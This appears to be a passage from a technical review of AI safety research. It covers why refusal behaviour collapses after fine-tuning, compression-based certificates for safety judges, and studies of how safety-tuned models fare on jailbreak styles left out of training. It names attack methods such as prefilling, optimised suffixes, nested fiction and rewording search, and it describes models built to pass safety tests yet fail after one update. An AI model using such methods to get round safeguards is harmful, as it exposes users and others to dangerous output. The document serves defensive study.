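Ju and colleagues compared seven fine-tuning methods and found that their Hessian measure correlated with the generalisation gap. They also studied wrong labels, which are a familiar problem when annotators disagree about what is harmful. If annotators confuse the labels at known rates, the developer can reweight the loss so that on average it equals the loss under the true labels. Ju and colleagues combined this reweighting with limits on the distance from the pretrained weights. On six image tasks with labels written by automatic rules, accuracy was on average 3.26% higher than with existing fine-tuning methods. In other tests, the combination still worked at noise rates as high as 60%.

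Both papers predate 2025. The test data in these experiments came from the same datasets as the training data. Later researchers have used curvature to train image classifiers for kinds of images not in the training data. In 2026, researchers also used it to study how safety-tuned models lose their refusal behaviour after further fine-tuning.

### From flat minima to unfamiliar prompts

A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they raise it only a little. The intuition that flatness protects against distribution shift assumes that a change in the data moves the loss surface only slightly, so the loss at a flat minimum would stay low. This reasoning is sound for random noise and a linear classifier, and Arora and colleagues note that much the same analysis covers noise in the input and in the weights.

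Consider one layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input to x + d has the same effect on the layer's output as changing the weights by

ΔW = W d xᵀ / ‖x‖²,

since ΔW·x = W·d. The length of this weight change is ‖Wd‖/‖x‖. Suppose for simplicity that W leaves the length of vectors unchanged. If d is 1% as long as x, the equivalent weight change has length 0.01. If a rewritten prompt replaces x with a vector of the same length at right angles to it, the weight change has length 1.41. In the worked case, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.032 in any single direction, so this change is about 45 standard deviations out. A translated or fictionalised request replaces many of the vectors that enter the first layer and usually changes how many there are. Guarantees for limited input changes do exist, but they require a stated limit on d.

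The attacker also influences the direction of ΔW through the wording, so it is not random. Suppose the whole trace of 100 belonged to a single direction in weight space. By the second-order formula, a change of length 1 in that direction would raise the loss by 50, while a random change of the same length spread over seven billion weights would raise it by about 0.000000007 on average. The trace determines the average effect of random changes but gives little protection against a change in that single direction.

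The new, 21st jailbreak style poses a further difficulty. If some weights affect the output only on prompts in that style, changing them does not change the loss over the 20 training styles. The loss is therefore flat in those weights, and they add nothing to the Hessian trace.

Sharpness may still correlate usefully with generalisation in practice. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested this on modern networks in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*. In many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the curvature but not the outputs, so they scaled the perturbation of each weight to the size of that weight. In 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test images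 and on shifted versions. They also fine-tuned image and text models. Overall, sharpness mostly correlated with training settings such as the learning rate, and in several cases the sharper models made fewer errors on shifted data.

Other evidence favours flatter models. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite Cha and colleagues (2021), who proposed the weight-averaging method SWAD, for the common expectation that flatter models are more robust. In *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2025) compare training methods on five image benchmarks that leave out one domain at a time, for instance by training on photographs and cartoons and testing on sketches. This is similar to leaving out a jailbreak style. Average accuracy was 62.9% for SGD and 63.3% for Adam, both standard methods, and 64.1% to 65.3% for three methods that seek flat minima.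 The gain is real but small, and AdaHessian, which uses curvature to scale its steps but which they do not class as a flatness method, also reached 64.1%.

Cho and colleagues reached 66.9% with their own method, which evens out how much each weight contributes to progress on unseen data. They conclude that seeking flatness is not enough. These results give developers of safety models a reason to try flatness-seeking training and test it on styles left out of the training data, but the results cannot provide a bound for a style that an attacker picks because the model fails on it.

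### When the weights change after release

Curvature bears more directly on shifts in a model's weights. Developers often fine-tune a released model for a new purpose, which changes its weights even if the harmful prompts stay the same. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this damages safety. It describes curvature with the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly a change in each weight direction alters the model's output probabilities. If a later update changes the weights by Δ, the loss in safety is approximately ½ · ΔᵀFΔ.

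For an update of length s in a random direction among p weights, this quantity averages s² · Tr(F)/(2p), which is the noise formula with σ² = s²/p. With billions of weights, the predicted damage is negligible. But Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo began to lose their refusals within five training steps on ordinary instruction data.

Their explanation has three conditions. Safety must depend on a small number of sharply curved directions. The new task's gradient g must at first be almost perpendicular to them, which makes the fine-tuning look harmless. And the curvature of the new task's loss must bend the path towards them. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by approximately

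−t·g + (t²/2)·G·g,

where G is the Hessian of the new task's loss. The first term avoids the sensitive directions, but the second need not. Movement into them then grows with t², and since the damage grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16.

The damage that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only where the conditions hold. Their lower bound on the movement subtracts a term for the initial overlap and ignores cubic terms, so the fourth-power law applies after the curvature term exceeds that overlap and before the approximation breaks down. They did not measure how strongly the curvature bends the path, a measurement they describe as computationally prohibitive.

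They instead tested experimentally whether the sensitive directions are few and whether updates that overlap with them do more harm. They estimated F from 100 safe answers. If each answer contributes one gradient, this estimate can have at most 100 curved directions for any network, so the informative finding is how fast the curvature falls off within those 100. They then fine-tuned two small models, training either all the weights or only small added matrices (LoRA). Another model scored the harmfulness of the fine-tuned models' answers to the 520 AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5.

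| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred maths problems made the Qwen model much more harmful but had very little effect on the Llama model. Springer and colleagues write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama with LoRA scored 1.10 after both the summaries and the maths, marginally below its starting score. When they trained all the weights, their overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, separated all but one of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. With LoRA, it did not clearly track harmfulness. The score is calculated from the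 weight change, so a developer can compute it only after training the new model, though before testing it.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes the geometry differently. It reports that safety training reduces the relevant curvature, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates sharpness again in some of the model's late layers. The model still represents the request as harmful but no longer reliably refuses it. The two accounts are compatible if safety training lowers the curvature overall but leaves it concentrated in a few directions. Either way, the curvature measured at release can change during the next round of training. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that guardrails weakened more when the new task's data resembled the original safety data, and that low similarity reduced the harmfulness score by up to 10.33%.

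Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that, under mild conditions, no test that looks only at a model's inputs and outputs can certify that the model will remain safe after an update. This holds even with unlimited queries, and even if the update is a single training step on harmless data. They also produced language models that passed standard safety tests and failed after one such step. These models were made to show that the problem can occur, so we can't infer from them how often ordinary safety-tuned models behave this way. A held-out certificate is a test of this kind, so it no longer applies once the weights change.

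The theorem of Bakman and colleagues does not rule out guarantees that use the weights. Suppose a developer could prove that the safety loss has a negligible gradient at W and a curvature of at most λ in every direction within a distance s of W. Any update of length up to s would then raise the loss by at most λs²/2, which is 0.05 for λ = 10 and s = 0.1. The calculation must use the largest curvature rather than the average, because fine-tuning may follow the sharpest direction. If the developer knew only that the Hessian's trace was at most 100 and that no curvature was negative, the limit would rise to 0.5. Either limit would apply only to the distribution of harmful prompts that defines the safety loss.

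## Compression bounds and certificates for safety judges

The Hessian bounds depend on a maximum curvature that nobody can compute from a sample. Compression bounds instead measure complexity by file size, which anyone can check. If a developer can write down everything that fine-tuning changed in a hundred bits, there are only 2¹⁰⁰ possible changes of that length. A thousand examples are already enough to make it unlikely that any of the resulting models has a true failure rate above 7% yet makes no errors on them.

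### From file size to KL divergence

Imagine a decoder, a fixed program that already contains the pretrained model and turns a string of bits into a fine-tuned one. No valid string may be the beginning of another, so the decoder can tell where each one ends. Let K(h) be the length in bits of the string for model h. By Kraft's inequality, a standard result in coding theory, the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all valid strings is at most 1. The developer can therefore use these numbers as prior probabilities:

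P(h) = 2^(−K(h)).

A model with a ten-bit string gets a probability of 1/1,024, and every further bit halves it. If the posterior puts all its probability on one model h, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(h)), so

KL(Q‖P) = K(h) · ln 2 ≈ 0.69 · K(h).

This is the Occam's razor bound with file size as the penalty. It also avoids a problem with the Gaussian bounds, whose KL term becomes infinite when the weights have no noise. The developer rounds the trained weights to a short list of allowed values (quantisation), which leaves finitely many possible models, and the certificate applies to the exact model deployed.

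In theory, the best choice for K(h) is the length of the shortest program that produces h, but nobody can compute that length. Any code that works is at least as long, so using its length instead keeps the bound valid. The code must also include the file's length, because a compressed file does not mark where it ends. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, account for this by adding twice the logarithm of the length to the KL term. Lamb and colleagues' safety-judge certificates use a slightly shorter code for the length, which adds 11 bits to an 80-bit file and 28 bits to a million-bit file.

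The decoder must not depend on the sample, so the file has to contain whatever the developer learned from the sample, including choices about the method. A developer who tries K configurations and keeps the best one must use log₂ K bits, rounded up, to record which one it was. A thousand configurations take only 10 bits.

### From image classifiers to language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports the first non-vacuous guarantees for networks of a practical size. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, the bound was an error rate of 96.5%. In 2022 Lotfi and colleagues brought this down to 93.5%, and reached 58.2% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Instead of training all the weights θ, they trained a much shorter list of numbers w and set

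θ = θ₀ + P·w,

where θ₀ is the starting point and P a fixed random matrix. They then quantised w and compressed the result. When they started from a network already trained on other images, the file became shorter and the bound tighter. Safety fine-tuning benefits in the same way, because the pretrained model is part of the decoder and adds nothing to the file.

Training the prior on part of the data gave much lower error bounds, such as 16.6% on CIFAR-10. But they argue that such bounds explain no more than a held-out test does, and Picard-Weibel and colleagues later argued the same.

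Their title claims that compression explains generalisation, but this is still disputed. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, objects that the KL term stays almost flat as the training set grows, although a good measure should reflect how more data changes the difficulty of the problem. It adds that a bound on a heavily compressed network with a large training error may measure the quality of the compression more than anything about the original network. Both are reasonable objections to compression as an explanation, but a certificate only needs to be true of the deployed model, which here is the compressed one.

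Language models posed further problems. Each word in a text depends on the words before it, so words are not independent draws. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, therefore treated each whole document as one draw. The usual loss has no upper limit, so they bounded it by mixing the model's predictions with a little uniform guessing. To shorten the file, they combined a random subspace with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces the full change to a weight matrix with the product of two thin matrices.

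For a model with 124 million weights, the upper limit on how often it gets the next token (a word or part of a word) wrong was 96.41%. Random guessing is wrong 99.99% of the time, and LoRA alone gave a limit of 100%. Models with up to 849 million weights had similar limits. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. Training had started from random weights, so the file had to contain everything the model had learned about language. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to larger models by counting tokens rather than documents as data points.

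### An adaptor of 80 bits

A safety judge such as Llama Guard can already classify text before a developer adapts the judge to new rules. Lamb and colleagues asked whether such an adaptation could be small enough to certify from its training data.

Standard LoRA trains too many numbers to give a useful bound. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it trains 8,192 numbers even at rank 1, its smallest setting, and a judge has many such matrices. On BeaverTails, the largest of the four benchmarks, the shortest LoRA file was about 0.8 million bits. Even if that judge made no errors on all 300,567 examples, the bound would guarantee only an error rate of at most 84%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

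A more compact method, TinyLoRA, fixes nearly everything in advance. It splits each pretrained matrix W₀ into standard factors U, Σ and V (the singular value decomposition), keeps the largest few components, and sets

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices P₁ to P_u are random, and the decoder can regenerate them from a stored seed. Training changes only the u numbers v₁ to v_u. In the most compact version, all the weight matrices in a layer share the same u numbers.

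Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so one trained number per layer at 2 bits each takes 64 bits in total. Ordinary quantisation also stores a 16-bit scale for each layer, the factor that turns rounded integers back into weights. These scales add 512 bits, more than the trained numbers themselves. Lamb and colleagues introduce LoRA-GT, which uses one scale for all layers and so needs 80 bits instead of 576. At 2 bits, each number is −1, 0 or 1 times the scale, so fine-tuning either moves a layer a fixed distance forwards or backwards along one preset direction, or leaves it unchanged.

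For the certificate they use a version of the Catoni bound that gives the same value as the Seeger form. With no errors on the sample, it reduces to

R_D(h) ≤ 1 − exp(−[K(h) · ln 2 + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)] / n).

This calculation uses n = 792, the size of their smallest benchmark, and δ = 0.05, and omits the few bits for the seed and for choosing among configurations. The 80-bit adaptor becomes 91 bits once the code includes its length. The KL term is then 63.1 and the confidence term 6.7, so the exponent is −69.8/792 and the bound is 8.4%. The 576-bit adaptor becomes 592 bits, and its bound is 41%. Sharing the scale therefore lowers the bound by about 32 percentage points without changing the error count.

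### Certificates for five judges

The certified quantity is the judge's risk over pairs of a prompt and a response. The prompt comes from a distribution D, and a fixed generator (one or more language models) writes the response. Lamb and colleagues tuned five judges, Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion, on four public benchmarks:

- **Egida** has responses from ten open-weight models to jailbreak attempts, with labels from a majority vote of five annotators.
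- **OpenAI Moderation** has user prompts only, so no generator is involved.
- **Aegis 2.0** counts a conversation as unsafe if either the prompt or the response is.
- **BeaverTails** has responses from one model, Alpaca-7B, and labels only the response.

The table gives the range over the five judges. The certificates hold at 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Examples | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | Standard LoRA test error |
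|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

Lamb and colleagues also certified the Brier score, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the true label, which brings the total to 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss. In all 40, LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate and standard LoRA's certificate was vacuous.

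The Egida certificates are far above the 8.4% of the worked example because these judges also make errors on the sample. With a 16% error rate on the 792 examples, the same 91 bits give a bound of about 35%. BeaverTails has so much data that the file length hardly matters, and the best certificate, 16.9%, is within a percentage point of that judge's test error. With that much data, 4 bits per number usually gave better certificates than 2, because the rounding errors worsened the bound more than the extra bits did. On the two smallest benchmarks, 2 bits worked better.

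The size of the judge made little difference to the certificate. Qwen3Guard's smallest model had a certificate of 17.4% on BeaverTails, and its largest, with more than ten times as many weights, had one of 16.9%. The length of the adaptor's file mattered more. Ordering the adaptation methods by file length also ordered them by certificate in 39 of the 40 cases.

LoRA-GT's smaller adaptors make more errors than standard LoRA's. Their test error was 2.1 to 6.7 points higher on BeaverTails, where the gap was smallest overall, and 3.1 to 9.2 points higher on Egida. For the smaller Llama Guard on Aegis, it was 16.4 points higher, which more than doubled the error rate. Lamb and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally slight, but a developer who adopts LoRA-GT for its certificate may deploy a noticeably worse judge.

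On Egida, the smallest benchmark, the Brier certificates were between 0.307 and 0.337. Assigning 50% to every case always gives a Brier score of 0.25, so these certificates do not establish that the judge's probabilities are better than that baseline.

As with any pretrained prior, the proof fails if the judge was trained on the certification sample. Lamb and colleagues write that they are not aware of the benchmarks being in the judges' training data, but all four datasets are public.

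### What a held-out test would have given

Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with held-out bounds. They set aside 0.1% to 50% of each training set, tuned the judge on the rest and tested it on the held-out part. When that part was very small, the certificate was tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. But the held-out bound became tighter once they set aside about 10% of those two datasets, or 1% of Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

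Holding out ten per cent of Egida would take only 79 examples and leave the developer 713 for training. In the worked case, zero errors on those 79 examples would certify a risk of at most 3.7%, which is close to what the 3/n rule gives and less than half the 8.4% from the 80-bit adaptor.

A held-out test can also certify the standard LoRA judges that the compression bound cannot. BeaverTails has a separate test set of 33,396 examples, on which the largest Qwen3Guard with standard LoRA had an error rate of 14.1%. If we treat that set as independent draws and divide δ among the six LoRA settings tried, the held-out bound is about 14.7%, which is lower than every LoRA-GT certificate on the benchmark. The vacuous certificates for standard LoRA therefore result from the compression-bound method and are not evidence that those judges generalise badly.

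PAC-Bayes still has the advantage that every labelled example can be used for training, and it shows how much an adaptation's complexity loosens the bound. It also lets the developer choose between adaptors after seeing the data, which adds a few bits to the complexity term.

But the judge with the lowest certificate does not always have the lowest test error. With the smaller Llama Guard on Egida, Lamb and colleagues found that choosing by certificate gave an adaptor with 20.4% test error and a 39.4% certificate, while choosing by error on held-out data gave one with 16.8% test error and a 56.8% certificate. The test set has only 196 examples, so the difference is about seven errors. Across all four benchmarks, test error averaged 21.7% when choosing by certificate and 20.9% when choosing by held-out error.

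Training on all the data matters most when there is very little of it. Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, obtained non-vacuous bounds from as few as 100 examples, with networks as large as Mistral-7B, a language model with about seven billion weights. They averaged the weights of several models that other people had already fine-tuned, and used the new data only to learn how much each model should count. The KL term then depends on a handful of numbers, however large the networks are. Some existing merging methods gave useful bounds unchanged, and others did so only when trained to minimise the bound itself. They report certificates only for tasks where merging worked, which were five of eight image datasets and some of the language tasks. A developer with several safety judges trained on other data could try the same approach, but these experiments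 did not include safety tasks.

### Which attacks a certificate covers

The theorem applies to any distribution, as long as the sample and the future cases are independent draws from it. Egida consists of jailbreak attempts, so its certificates show that a developer can certify a judge against known attacks.

The certified distribution also depends on which models generated the responses. On Egida, the certificate covers a mixture of ten models and does not carry over to any one of them. If each model had written a tenth of the responses, a judge with a certified error bound of 36% could still be wrong on every response from three of them.

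After any change that Lamb and colleagues class as distribution shift, such as a new system prompt, the developer needs a new labelled sample. Recomputing the certificate for an existing adaptor then takes one pass over that sample. The developer no longer needs a compression bound at this point. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) prove for a similar bound, in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, that the file-length term disappears if nobody used the new sample to choose the model. The certificate is then an ordinary held-out test on the new distribution.

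A short file doesn't help with a 21st jailbreak style, so somebody still has to collect attempts in that style and label the results.

### From judge errors to jailbreaks

The judge's risk is also different from the probability that a jailbreak succeeds. Suppose the system blocks every response that the judge labels unsafe. A harmful response reaches the user only if the generator writes one and the judge misses it. The judge's risk adds this to the false alarms:

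risk = P(unsafe and judged safe) + P(safe and judged unsafe).

A certificate on the risk is therefore also an upper limit on the share of all responses that are harmful and get past the judge. This helps estimate total harm over the certified distribution. To bound the fraction of harmful responses that the judge misses, we have to divide this limit by the share of responses that are harmful.

The best BeaverTails certificate bounds the judge's overall error rate at 16.9%. If half of all responses are harmful, the judge misses at most 34% of them. If only 10% are harmful, the certificate doesn't limit the miss rate at all, because the judge could miss every harmful response or catch them all and make only false alarms. A separate certificate computed on harmful responses alone would bound the miss rate directly, but it requires a large enough sample of labelled harmful responses.

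AISI's question about the remaining jailbreak probability concerns the chat model itself. The method of Zhu and colleagues comes closer to addressing it because it certifies a model's own answers. A chat model picks its words at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Zhu and colleagues treat each answer as a fixed function of the prompt, the model and a list of random numbers that do not depend on the model. The compression bound then applies, because the random numbers can be treated as part of the randomly drawn data, along with the prompt.

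To keep the file short, they trained a teacher model with standard LoRA, then trained a student with TinyLoRA to imitate it. Only the student's file counts toward the bound, so the teacher's can be any size. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the certified accuracy of a model with four billion weights was 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy. The bound for standard LoRA was again vacuous.

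In principle, a developer could replace the check for a correct answer with a check for a harmful one, and so bound the probability of a harmful answer over the distribution of the training prompts. However, this bound has the square-root form, so the gap between the bound and the rate measured on the sample does not shrink when the model gives no harmful answers. If the gap were the same size as in these experiments, a model with no harmful answers on the sample would still have an upper bound of 6% to 11%, which is high for a jailbreak rate.

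The check itself would probably be a safety judge, and its misses count too:

P(harmful) ≤ P(judged unsafe) + P(harmful and judged safe).

The developer can bound the first term with the method of Zhu and colleagues and the second with a judge certificate, dividing δ between the two bounds. With a gap of 6 points and a judge certificate of 16.9%, the total would be about 23% even if the judge flagged nothing on the sample. The judge certificate would also need labelled responses from the newly tuned model, since fine-tuning the chat model changes the generator.

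## How safety-tuned models perform on jailbreak styles absent from training

The evidence on prompts outside the certified distribution comes from experiments in which researchers train a model on some kinds of prompt and test it on others. Four studies from 2026 do this with open-weight models of about two to nine billion parameters. In all four, some of the effect of safety training carried over to prompts unlike those in training, but the amount varied widely between models, jailbreak styles and training methods.

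### Similar scores on familiar data, different failure rates elsewhere

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, tested whether the order of training examples affects safety on unfamiliar prompts. They used versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B whose refusals other developers had removed. The training data were about 7,400 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and an unsafe one. All five methods they compared use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the safe answer more likely and the unsafe one less likely, relative to a reference copy of the model. Their own method, Staged-Competence, starts with pairs where the untuned model's answer already resembles the safe one, then introduces harder pairs over three stages, replacing the reference copy after each stage.

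They measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data, which is how often the tuned model gives the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one. They also measured how often the model gave harmful answers to requests from three other public datasets and under several attacks. The table gives their results for Qwen3 8B, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds. The attack columns cover prefilling, which forces the model to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, and suffixes, which are strings of text optimised on another version of the model.

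| Order of training pairs | Reward accuracy, familiar data | Harmful answers, three other datasets | Prefilling succeeds | Suffix succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (standard DPO) | 86.1% | 38.1% | 60.0% | 31.6% |
| Fixed, easy to hard | 86.3% | 34.5% | 59.3% | 29.4% |
| Growing pool of harder pairs | 86.0% | 18.8% | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Three stages, random within each | 89.2% | 34.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% |
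| Staged-Competence | 88.8% | 13.3% | 23.5% | 13.4% |

Training with the method that had the highest reward accuracy led to harmful answers on 34.1% of the unfamiliar requests, compared with 18.8% for the method with the lowest. Across all three models, Staged-Competence raised reward accuracy by only one to three points over standard DPO, but it cut the average rate of harmful answers to unfamiliar prompts from 23.5% to 9.9%. Scores on tests of general ability fell by at most about three points.

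However, a model can rank two given answers correctly and still write a harmful answer of its own, so reward accuracy is not a failure rate, and the table does not compare the same risk on two distributions. The table does show that a developer who chose between these methods by their scores on familiar data could easily choose a much less safe one.

Reducing the training data also affected the models unevenly. In separate single runs of Staged-Competence, halving the data lowered Qwen3's reward accuracy from 89.6% to 84.4% and raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 46%. Llama 3's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%, but its rate of harmful answers rose by only about one point. Qwen3's 4% is far below its 13.3% in the main experiment, which used the same method and only a slightly smaller share of the data for training, so a single training run is weak evidence about unfamiliar prompts.

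The unfamiliar datasets differ from the training data partly in topic. Harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data accounted for 39% of the test prompts. With standard DPO, the models answered 29.7% of these prompts harmfully, compared with 16.5% in the better-covered categories. Staged-Competence reduced the rates to 7.5% and 4.4%. The failure rate on malware requests, which were 2.1% of the training data, fell from 24.2% to 3.8%, so a better training method can greatly reduce failures even on topics with little coverage.

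### Teaching the reason for a refusal

In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) test unseen wording more directly. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 16,000 general instructions and 4,000 safety examples with suitable responses. A second version used the same examples but added GPT-4o's explanations of why each request was harmful or safe and how the response followed. Neither version added jailbreak prompts. They tested the models on SorryBench, which has harmful requests in 44 categories, in plain form and in 20 altered styles.

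The table shows the failure rates before and after adding the reasons.

| Model | Plain requests | Writing styles | Persuasion | Encodings | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.9% → 14.1% | 31.9% → 11.3% | 9.7% → 7.6% | 2.7% → 0.1% | 50.3% → 7.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1% → 13.4% | 19.0% → 13.2% | 4.6% → 5.6% | 0.5% → 0.7% | 15.5% → 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% → 10.2% | 13.9% → 5.8% | 3.0% → 4.0% | 0.1% → 6.0% | 15.6% → 5.0% |
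| Mistral 7B | 52.1% → 9.6% | 37.2% → 8.4% | 10.3% → 5.4% | 10.9% → 2.5% | 52.9% → 8.2% |

The reasons helped most with requests in other languages, where the failure rate fell by at least half on every model. They also helped with plain requests, so part of the gain is better safety training overall. But persuasion became slightly more successful against two models, and encoded requests noticeably more so against Llama 3.1.

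The low failure rates on encoded requests are weak evidence about the effect of safety training. Before any fine-tuning, the four models failed on only 0.3% to 4.1% of them, compared with 70% to 78% of plain requests. Models of this size probably can't decode the requests well enough to give a harmful answer, so a more capable model might comply more often.

Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary refusals depend on surface cues rather than reasoning. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, they disabled the attention heads most useful for telling right from wrong answers to commonsense questions. The model's accuracy on such questions fell from 41.4% to 23.8%, but 99.6% of its answers on the safety test were still safe. This shows that the model does not need those heads to refuse undisguised requests, but not whether they help it recognise disguised ones.

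### Mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the usual explanation for failures on new jailbreak styles, called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form where its safety training has no effect. If the hypothesis is correct, failures should be concentrated in styles that the model understands but its safety data omit.

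Some safety-tuned models fail much more often on requests in other languages than on plain requests, but others do not. Hu and colleagues found that Meta's own safety-tuned Llama 3.1 8B failed on 3.4% of plain requests and 21.4% of those in other languages. The smaller Llama 3.2 model showed a similar gap, with 7.5% and 26.6%. When they trained Llama 2 on refusals and then applied ordinary DPO, it failed on 6.6% of plain requests and 26.4% of those in other languages. The same procedure left no such gap on Llama 3.1 or Llama 3.2, which failed slightly less often in other languages than on plain requests.

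Kumar and colleagues found that larger Qwen3 models trained with standard DPO gave harmful answers to unfamiliar requests more often than smaller ones. This also fits the hypothesis if capabilities grow faster than safety training generalises. With Staged-Competence, the rate stayed between 2% and 8% at all three sizes. These were single runs, and the difference between the two methods shows that the mismatch depends on how developers train as well as on which styles their data contain.

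### Answering first, then checking

Another way to defend against unseen jailbreak styles is to check the answer instead of the request. Harmful intent well hidden in a question often becomes obvious once the model starts to answer it. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write a short summary of the answer they would give, check it against written safety policies, and then either answer or refuse. Users see only the final answer or refusal.

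Cao and colleagues' training set has 80,426 examples. Most come from WildJailbreak, a public collection of plain and disguised requests, including harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rest include three kinds of attack, which use repeated rewriting by an attacking model, persuasion, and automatic variation of jailbreak templates. To measure the effect of adding these attacks, Cao and colleagues also trained a version of the model without them. The table shows failure rates for Qwen2.5 7B, as judged by Llama Guard 3, on three attack methods that neither version was trained on.

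| Training | Scenario rewriting | Tree search over rewordings | Nested fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's released model | 91.4% | 83.1% | 62.9% |
| WildJailbreak, ordinary responses (262,000) | 45.1% | 59.4% | 4.8% |
| WildJailbreak, answer then check (63,000) | 26.2% | 25.6% | 2.2% |
| Full set, answer then check (80,000) | 15.3% | 14.4% | 1.9% |

The checking format helped on all three and used a quarter as many examples as ordinary training on WildJailbreak. Adding other attack types to the training data reduced two of the failure rates by a further 11 points. Some of that reduction may come from the 17,000 extra examples, since the comparison changes both the variety and the quantity of the data.

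A method that transfers well to most unseen jailbreak styles can still do badly on one of them. Cao and colleagues write that the version trained only on WildJailbreak beat ordinary training across all methods, but their results include an exception. This version failed 24.9% of the time on varied templates, which it had not seen, according to another judge, the HarmBench classifier. The model with ordinary responses failed 0.6% of the time.

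They also reimplemented deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the reimplementation failed on 15.3% of a fixed set of rewritten requests and 4.5% of persuasive ones, compared with 10.2% and 3.2% for answer-then-check. Both attack types were in the answer-then-check training data, so this comparison provides little evidence about transfer to unseen attack styles. It also doesn't measure how well OpenAI's own version works.

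### Training on trick questions

Most training on reasons still uses safety examples. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead trained models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether skipping an exam is a good way to avoid failing it. They reasoned that a model trained to notice a misleading premise might also notice a misleading jailbreak. A frozen copy of the same model, given notes on each trap, supervised the answers during training. About 1% of the questions were related to safety, and the researchers did not test the effect of removing them.

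Training on trick questions was compared with ordinary safety fine-tuning on 2,500 openly unsafe requests and 2,500 sensitive but harmless ones, none of them jailbreaks. The failure rate is the share of answers that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe or controversial. For a 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, ordinary safety fine-tuning left the failure rate on WildJailbreak at 83%, while training on trick questions alone reduced it to 72%. For Qwen3 4B, the rate fell from 82% to 74% with safety fine-tuning and to 64% with trick questions.

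Safety fine-tuning helped somewhat against other disguised requests. On Strata-Sword, another jailbreak benchmark, it reduced the DeepSeek model's failure rate from 59% to 38%, and training on trick questions first brought it down to 25%, so the two kinds of training appear to complement each other. But failure rates of 64% and 72% are still very high, and the combined training raised the DeepSeek model's refusals of harmless requests from 4.8% to 8.4%. When Wang and colleagues added trick questions to a stronger existing safety method, the average attack success rate over three models and three benchmarks fell only from 17.4% to 15.1%.

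### What counts as a new style

An attack left out of training can still produce prompts similar to those in the training data. For example, tree search and repeated rewriting both use an attacking model to revise a request until it succeeds. Cao and colleagues count tree search as unseen because only repeated rewriting was in the training data, but training on repeated rewriting probably teaches a model something about tree search too. They also count nested fiction as unseen, but one of their example training prompts asks the model to imagine being an intergalactic negotiator, so fictional framing was already familiar. This may explain why the failure rate on nested fiction was only about 2%.

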